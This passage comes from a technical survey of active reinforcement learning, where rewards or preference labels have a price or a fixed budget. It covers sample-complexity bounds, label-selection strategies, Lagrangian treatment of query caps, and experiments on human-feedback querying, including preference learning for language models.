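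The agent labels its pool without considering which rewards could change a decision. In Late Fork, with a separate value for each pair, it would ask about the unavoidable actions on the path as well as the two at the fork.

### Counting both budgets in a small table

Kong and Yang's bound for the tabular case is $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2 + H^3S^2A/\varepsilon$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps per episode, this is 3 million episodes, or 15 million steps.

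If the reward may differ for each of the 200 combinations of step, state and action, and the person is right 80% of the time, the formula $H\dim(\mathcal F)^2/\Delta^2$ gives about 89,000 questions before constants. A majority vote needs fewer questions when answers about one combination give no information about the others. With 27 answers per combination, or 5,400 in all, each majority is wrong with a probability of about 0.023%, so all 200 are right with a probability of at least 95%. If the agent can see the answers as they arrive, it can stop asking about a combination as soon as one answer leads by six. That takes about ten questions per combination, or 2,000 in all, and is nearly as reliable.

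At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exploration bound rises from 3 million episodes to 255 million, and the number of questions stays the same.

Kong and Yang simulated a smaller problem with two steps, 20 states, five features and $\Delta = 0.05$. After about 2,000 steps of exploration, the agent needed about 150 questions to come within 0.01 of the best policy. It needed about 70 to come within 0.02, compared with about 200 when it chose questions from the pool at random. The formula gives 20,000 questions for this problem before constants, so it is a poor guide to the actual number.

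### Close calls

The margin removes $\varepsilon$ from the bound. In the simulation, an agent with 100 reward queries fell 0.05 short of the best policy at $\Delta = 0.02$ and 0.005 short at $\Delta = 0.1$.

One hard combination can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Suppose the person in the table example is right only 55% of the time about one of the 200 combinations, and the agent doesn't know which. A list of questions fixed in advance must then include about 1,200 questions on every combination, or 240,000 in all. An agent that sees the answers as they arrive, and stops asking about a combination once one answer leads the other by 42, needs about 14,350 in all because the easy combinations reach that lead quickly.

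The agent doesn't have to know $\Delta$ in advance. It can guess 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and stop when all the fitted values are far enough from 1/2, which adds only a logarithmic factor. Without a margin, the guarantee is no longer useful. Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker assumption that allows close calls if they are rare. Even in the most favourable version, their bound on the number of queries grows with the square of the number of episodes, so it exceeds the number of steps.

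The margin also helps only because the reward is defined by a majority. A pair has reward 1 if the person calls it good 51% of the time, but 0 if they do so 49% of the time. If the reward were the average rating, like the cure rate in the medical trial, a margin around 1/2 would not help. The agent would need to estimate each average to within about $\varepsilon/H$. Replacing $\Delta$ with $\varepsilon/H$ in the same argument gives about $H^3\dim(\mathcal F)^2/\varepsilon^2$ questions, so the number of questions again depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$.

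### Comparisons instead of ratings

The number of queries also depends on the required accuracy in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where a person compares two stretches of behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, and the probability that the person prefers the first stretch is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. The algorithm needs about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some answers are nearly certain, because the agent learns little from them. It is 4 if every comparison is a toss-up, and about 150 if the most predictable answer has a probability of 99.3%.

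Another version, meant to use fewer comparisons, collects a batch of pairs and uses experimental design to choose which to ask about. Each pair gives a vector of feature differences, and the agent repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of its information matrix. This shrinks the region of plausible weights in all directions at once. The agent stops when the chosen questions provide as much information as asking about every pair once. The guarantee doesn't show that this reduces the number of comparisons, but in a test where a simulated cart balanced a pole, this version needed the fewest of the three to match ordinary reinforcement learning.

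None of the preference-based versions used more than 150 comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning used 4.9 million rewards. However, the preference-based versions ran 900 updates of the underlying learning algorithm, compared with 50 for the ordinary agent. If each update took the same number of simulator steps, each preference-based agent needed about 88 million steps of practice, while the ordinary agent needed 4.9 million. The preferences were also simulated rather than given by people.

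Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the determinant rule because it accounts for how uncertain a comparison is but not for which answer is ahead. If the agent believes that answer A beats answer B by 1 to 5 points, it doesn't need to ask, however wide that range is, but it does need to ask if the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their simple rule is to query the pair for which the uncertainty minus the size of the estimated difference is largest.

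The proof of this advantage covers $d$ unrelated comparisons, one with a small difference $\varepsilon$ and the others with a difference of 1. A rule based only on uncertainty needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels because it keeps querying the easy comparisons too, while the new rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

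Their more elaborate algorithm has a guarantee for every problem of this kind. The main term in its label count matches a lower bound up to a factor that depends on how one-sided the clearest preference is. At the end, it also requests each label from its main phase a second time, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for data the agent chose in response to earlier answers.

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's public data set of human preferences between chatbot answers, requesting labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods. The determinant rule did well early but then improved little, while the rule that selects the closest calls started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the learned reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models,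 used as judges, favoured the simple rule's choices, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The elaborate algorithm was run only on synthetic data. The agent in this work never explores, because the pairs of answers exist before it starts.

### Why few queries can still mean high regret

In active reinforcement learning, rewards count toward the agent's total even when it doesn't see them, so exploration isn't free. In the tabular example, 5,400 queries at $c = 0.5$ reduce its total reward by 2,700. If the agent earns 1 less per episode than the best policy during its 3 million episodes of exploration, it loses 3 million, more than a thousand times as much.

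The best target accuracy also changes. Suppose the agent will act for $n$ = 1 million episodes in total. On the most favourable count, $T$ episodes of exploration leave it with a policy that falls short by about $\sqrt{H^3SA/T}$ per episode. It can lose up to $H$ in each episode of exploration, so its total loss is at most about

$$HT + n\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{T}}.$$

The total loss is smallest, at about 550,000, with about 37,000 episodes of exploration, which corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 0.37$. Aiming for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would take half the run and could lose about 2.5 million. Even if every reward query were free, the smallest total loss would grow as $n^{2/3}$, the rate for bandits with paid queries, because the agent ignores reward while it explores. Chen and Zhang cite an algorithm that sees every reward and improves its policy as it goes. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAn}$,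 or about 71,000 here, ignoring constants.

Kong and Yang's agent can also ask about any stored pair any number of times, but an agent that can ask only about its current action has to revisit the pair for each of the 27 answers.

Regret that leaves out the price of queries is also a poor guide to total cost. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* has one variant for low regret and one for a good final policy. The final-policy variant performed poorly during training in the cart test, as its design would suggest. The low-regret variant has regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, but any algorithm with that rate needs a number of comparisons proportional to $T$ in the worst case. At a price of $c$ each, these comparisons cost a total proportional to $cT$, which for large $T$ far exceeds the remaining regret of order $\sqrt T$. The Monitored MBIE-EB bound does count request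 costs, but it limits the number of steps on which the agent falls short, not its total loss.

Kong and Yang's query count also doesn't depend on how long the agent will use what it learns. If only 100 episodes remain, the best possible return in the example is 500, so an agent that paid 2,700 for queries would do worse than one that made none.

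## A price for each label or a fixed labelling budget

Kong and Yang's agent could ask any number of questions for free. In practice, a team usually has to pay for each label or has a fixed number of labels, called a labelling budget. Chaudhari and colleagues study a simple version of the budget problem. Their agent learns from a stored data set, so it doesn't explore, and labels are free until the budget runs out.

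### Choosing which states to label

Each record in the data set has a state, an action and the next state, but no reward. The policy that collected the data took an expert's action half the time and a random action otherwise. The agent picks $B$ states, and every record that starts in one of them gets its true reward. The agent then sets the reward to zero in all other records, runs Q-learning on the whole data set and follows the resulting policy in the real environment.

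Three strategies choose the states from the data alone:

- **Visitation** samples states in proportion to how often they appear in the data.
- **Uniform** gives every state the same chance.
- **Guided** picks one state at a time. It starts out like visitation, then shifts towards states that lead directly to the one with the highest estimated value.

Three others also use an evaluator that reports the true expected return of any policy:

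- **Brute force** tries every set of $B$ states. With 50 states and a budget of 25, there are about $10^{14}$ sets, which would take more than 100,000 years at 2,000 evaluations a minute.
- **Sequential-greedy** adds whichever state raises the return most, then repeats.
- **Evolutionary search** tests a population of candidate selections and improves on the best ones over several rounds.

The table shows the average return with 30% of states labelled. Graph is a network of 16 states where every move earns a reward. Tree is a binary tree where 15% of moves go the wrong way. In TwoRooms, the agent must go through a doorway to reach a goal with a reward of 1. The Trap version adds six cells that end the episode with a penalty of 100. FrozenLake and CliffWalk are standard test grids.

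| Environment | Visitation | Uniform | Guided | Sequential-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −463 | −1,275 | −370 | −84 |
| FrozenLake | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| TwoRooms-Trap | −47.1 | −29.3 | −45.7 | 1.00 |

Sequential-greedy matched brute force in all six environments at every budget. No strategy without an evaluator was best everywhere, and all were far from the best possible choice.

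Assuming access to an evaluator is generous, because in practice it means deploying each policy and measuring its performance. Sequential-greedy needs 100 evaluations to choose eight of Graph's 16 states, while labelling all 16 would take only 16 labels. Its results therefore mainly show how much a good choice of labels can achieve. The evaluations could be worthwhile if the same selection worked for many data sets, and the chosen states did work about as well on data from slightly different policies. In four larger video-game environments, evolutionary search with 1,000 evaluations did not consistently beat the guided strategy.

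### Good routes, ways back and traps

Chaudhari and colleagues looked for common patterns in the best sets of states. In Graph, the best set starts with the goal and then adds states along high-return routes. In Tree, where moves can go wrong, it also includes states near those routes, so that the agent can get back on course after a wrong move. In environments with traps, the best sets include the traps early.

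These patterns depend partly on the learner counting a missing reward as zero, which means that labelling a state whose reward really is zero changes nothing. In TwoRooms, labelling only the goal, the one state with a nonzero reward, therefore gives the learner the same data as labelling everything. Uniform sampling probably does well there because it gives the rarely visited goal the same chance of being labelled as any other state. Chaudhari and colleagues instead attribute its success to the doorway, which the data-collecting policy seldom reaches, but the doorway's reward is zero, so labelling it can't help.

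Treating unlabelled rewards as zero also hides penalties, as it did in the monitored grids, so an unlabelled cliff seems safer to the agent than a labelled path with a reward of −1 per step. This makes labels next to the cliff and on traps valuable, because they correct the mistake.

Filling in the lowest possible reward would reverse the labelling priorities. In TwoRooms-Trap, an unlabelled trap would already count as −100, so labelling it would add nothing. Labels on safe states would become useful, because without them the agent would avoid the whole route. In environments where the lowest reward is zero, such as TwoRooms, this method is identical to filling in zero.

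Chaudhari and colleagues also tested a learner that doesn't fill in missing rewards. It updates its estimates only in labelled states and imitates the data-collecting policy elsewhere. With 30% of the states in TwoRooms-Trap labelled, the guided strategy now beat uniform sampling, scoring −41.2 against −53.5. The strategies' general strengths were otherwise similar, but this reversal shows that a label's value depends on what the learner does when the label is missing.

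### Keeping the labels to train a reward model

Both learners use a label only for the state that received it. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, instead use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts the missing rewards. They prove that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best by at most

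$$\Gamma(\mathcal D) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\sigma(s,a)$ is the model's uncertainty about a reward, $\alpha$ is a confidence factor and $d^*$ is the distribution of states and actions under the best policy. The term $\Gamma(\mathcal D)$ depends only on the stored data, so no choice of labels can reduce it.

The earlier experiments show that the data can have a large effect on the return. In the game Breakout, the team labelled 15% of the states in data from a policy that followed the expert 30% of the time. This took about 3,900 labels and led to a return of 16.3. Data from the expert alone contained only 3,535 distinct states, and labelling all of them led to a return of 5.6, because there were too few examples of anything but the expert's own play.

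The other term is smallest when the model is certain about the rewards the best policy would collect. The agent doesn't know that policy, so Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, approximates it. SURE multiplies a state's uncertainty by a measure of how easily the agent can get from there to states that currently look valuable. The query rules for the path with one fork followed the same reasoning.

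The table shows the percentage of states each strategy had to label to reach 95% of the return achieved with full labels. It also includes the information-directed method of Lindner and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to stored data.

| Task | SURE | Information-directed | Guided | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 2.88 |
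| HalfCheetah robot | 0.71 | 6.18 | 6.64 | 7.06 |

In TwoRooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of the records. In the medium maze, 0.20% of the two million records is roughly 4,000 labels. The original guided strategy was often little better than uniform sampling, probably because it looks only one step back from a valuable state. The information-directed method did well in the mazes, but its estimates of the difference between policies were less reliable for the robot.

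### What a cap does to the planning problem

A price per query and a cap on queries lead an agent to plan differently. An agent that pays for each query saves money by stopping querying early, while an agent with a cap of $B$ queries maximises reward alone within that limit.

In the trial of one unproven treatment, the agent can plan under a cap by adding the number of queries left, $k$, to its state. Giving the new treatment with a query is now worth

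$$m + m\,V_{n-1}(a+1,b,k-1) + (1-m)\,V_{n-1}(a,b+1,k-1),$$

where $m$ is again the new treatment's expected cure rate and $V_{n-1}$ is the best expected total from the remaining patients. The agent needs $k \ge 1$ for this option, and the fee of 0.5 has disappeared. Since $V_0(a,b,k) = 0$ for every $k$, queries left over at the end are worth nothing, so the agent uses any query that has even a small value.

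Suppose the agent has a cap of five queries, and the first patient recovers on the new treatment but the second doesn't. Using the remaining three queries is worth about 0.30 recoveries, so the agent continues. At a price of 0.5 per query, they would cost 0.9 on average, which is more than they are worth.

The next table gives the best expected gain for each cap over giving all 200 patients the established treatment. It leaves out query fees.

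| Cap | Expected gain in recoveries | Added by the last query allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 4.73 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5.28 | 0.22 |

A cap of one query is worthless because a single query can't change the choice of treatment. For caps of two or more, the table shows the value of a slightly larger budget. If a recovery is worth £20,000, allowing a fourth query is worth about £6,500. The agent makes that query only after three successes in a row, which happens a quarter of the time, so at £5,000 per evaluation it adds about £1,250 to the expected cost.

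### When a cap works like a price

A cap can also apply on average, so that some runs use more than $B$ queries if others use fewer. The standard tool for such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on each unit of a limited resource. For a given $\lambda$, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t - \lambda\, N\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of queries. This is active reinforcement learning with $c = \lambda$. If the best policy at that price makes $B$ queries on average, it is also the best policy under the average cap, because any better policy within the cap would also do better at that price. If each query also has a real price $c$, the agent acts as though the price were $c + \lambda$. When the cap is too loose to matter, $\lambda$ is zero.

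Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, prove a version of this for Pandora's Box, a problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize it finds. The optimal rule gives each box a score $g$, chosen so that the box's expected gain over a prize of $g$ equals the cost of opening it. The agent opens boxes from the highest score down and stops when its best prize is at least as high as every remaining score. If the budget only has to hold on average, the same rule is optimal when every cost is multiplied by a suitable $\lambda$ and ties are broken in a suitable way.

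Suppose there are very many boxes, with prizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent may open five on average. It should stop at the first prize above 0.8, which takes five boxes on average to find. Its expected prize is then 0.9. A price of $\lambda$ per box leads to the same stopping rule when $(1-0.8)^2/2 = \lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 0.02$.

An agent that can open at most five boxes in each run has an expected prize of at most $5/6$, or about 0.83. It can't save openings from a run where the first prize is 0.95 and use them in a run where the first five prizes are low.

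In the medical trial, the difference is larger. At any price above about 2.58 recoveries per query, the Bayes-optimal agent never queries. Just below that price, it queries until it sees three successes in a row or one failure, which takes 1.83 queries on average. No positive price therefore makes it optimal to plan on a single query.

The best plan under a strict cap of two queries is also not optimal at any price per query. After two successes, a third query is worth about 4.9 recoveries, so an agent that found it worthwhile to start querying would pay for the third too.

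At a price of exactly 2.58, the agent is indifferent between the three-success plan and never querying, so it can choose between them at random. Suppose a hospital group runs 100 such trials of different treatments and can make a total of 100 queries. If it follows the three-success plan in about 55 trials and ignores the new treatment in the others, it uses about 100 queries and expects to gain about 258 recoveries, whereas making one query in each trial would gain nothing.

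If the cap has to hold only on average, queries saved in one run can be used in another. This can improve the result substantially in a particular problem, as with the boxes, but it does not improve the growth rate of worst-case regret in bandits. With $K$ arms, $n$ steps and $B$ queries, *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* gives a lower bound proportional to $n\sqrt{K/B}$, which applies even if the cap holds only on average. Algorithms that never exceed the cap achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors.

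Adding the cost of the queries to this bound recovers the $n^{2/3}$ rate for paid queries. The earlier rough calculation for 10,000 steps gave 184 queries at a price of 2 and 22 at a price of 50. It therefore also gives the value of one more query under a cap, which is about 2 for an agent capped at 184 queries and about 50 for an agent capped at 22.

### Three studies with human feedback in mind

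*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) combines a price per query with a fixed query budget. In its method, SPARQ, a robot asks for help when its performance gets worse or stops improving, then must wait before asking again. Each request lowers the robot's recorded reward by $c$ and uses one query from the budget. The helper gives feedback and also corrects the robot's action.

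SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. All three methods that used feedback reached a 100% success rate, compared with 61% without feedback.

| Method | Share of the budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0% | 91.1 |
| Random requests | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Request help at every step | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ used about half as many queries as constant requests, but random requests did as well with slightly fewer queries. Muraleedharan and J H suggest that the task was so simple that the timing of requests hardly mattered. The test is also weak evidence about the effect of prices or caps, because no method used more than 27% of the budget and the price of 0.05 was tiny compared with returns near 200. Constant requests even had the highest return after costs. The price doesn't affect when SPARQ makes a request,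 because its rule depends only on progress, waiting time and the remaining budget.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) lets the agent ask a fixed number of questions after each episode, with no price per question. The agent sees its ordinary rewards without asking, and several trainers tell it whether particular actions were right. It asks about the actions in the episode whose correctness is most uncertain, and estimates each trainer's reliability from the answers. The four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Even the last is useful once the agent knows how unreliable it is, because the agent can treat that trainer's answers as evidence for the opposite.

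The team tested the method on a type 1 diabetes simulator, where the agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients. The table shows the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the target range.

| Patient | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

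Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, but choosing the questions added 5 to 8 percentage points. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing them added almost nothing. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when several actions are equally good, the agent can be very uncertain which is best, even though the answer doesn't matter. Their rule measures uncertainty about the best action, not what the agent would lose by choosing the wrong one. Because the number of questions per episode is fixed, the agent also keeps asking after the answers have stopped being useful.

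In language-model training, a label is usually a person's choice between two answers. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, count queries and regret separately, with no price per label and no fixed budget. Their algorithm asks for a label only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the best answer always beats the others by at least $\Delta$, the number of queries is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$ for $d$ features, however long the algorithm runs.

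The practical version, ADPO, obtains a label when the model predicts a small difference between two answers and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. Ji and colleagues used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model on a data set of 62,000 labelled pairs. With 32,000 of the labels, the model averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 after standard training on all the labels and 57.29 before either kind of training.

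The higher average comes entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where ADPO scored 45.5 against 41.9. It did slightly better on two others and worse on three, including a test of school mathematics. Some of the gain comes from the model's own predictions, which ADPO uses as labels for the pairs where the model is confident. When the team left those pairs out, the average was about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels.

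The threshold works like a price but is harder to interpret. Thresholds of 1.0, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 led to about 16,000, 24,000, 32,000 and 43,000 labels, and the average score was highest with 32,000 labels. A team with a fixed budget would have to find the right threshold by trial and error. Zhao and Jun's more recent rule fits a fixed budget more easily because it ranks the pairs, so a team can label from the top of the ranking until the money runs out.

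### Reviewers, contractors and laboratories

A price per label suits a team whose contractors charge by the label. The team can stop early and spend the money on something else, so the agent should also be able to stop early. If the team has a fixed sum that it can't spend on anything else, a cap on total spending is the better model. An agent given a price that doesn't account for this will stop buying labels while they are still useful.

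Salaried reviewers are closer to a cap that refills, because another label costs the company almost nothing until the reviewer's working day is full. *Confidence-Budget Matching* covers budgets of this kind. If $B_0$ new queries arrive every $N$ steps, worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{K n N/B_0}$. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day and gets 40 labels has about five times the regret bound of one that sees every reward. Its regret grows as $\sqrt n$ instead of $n^{2/3}$ because the total number of labels grows with the length of the run.

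Using each query as soon as it becomes available works well when cases arrive at random. It can fail if the cases that arrive when reviewers are free differ from the rest. For example, if the agent uses all its labels on the morning's cases and a different kind arrives in the afternoon, it never learns about the afternoon's cases. The agent can avoid this by querying only when its uncertainty about an action is large compared with $1/\sqrt{B(t)}$, where $B(t)$ is the total budget released so far. In this model, unused queries remain available, but in practice a reviewer's idle time is lost. The agent therefore has less reason to save queries than the model implies, unless it can store cases for the reviewer to judge later.

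Laboratory tests often need both models, because each test has a price and the equipment limits how many can run at once. Testing whether a proposed drug molecule works, for example, can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. The delay matters too, because an agent that has to order a whole batch before seeing any results can't stop after the first failure, whereas the agent in the medical trial can. If the first three patients in that trial had to be tested together, the agent would pay for three queries every time, instead of 1.83 on average.
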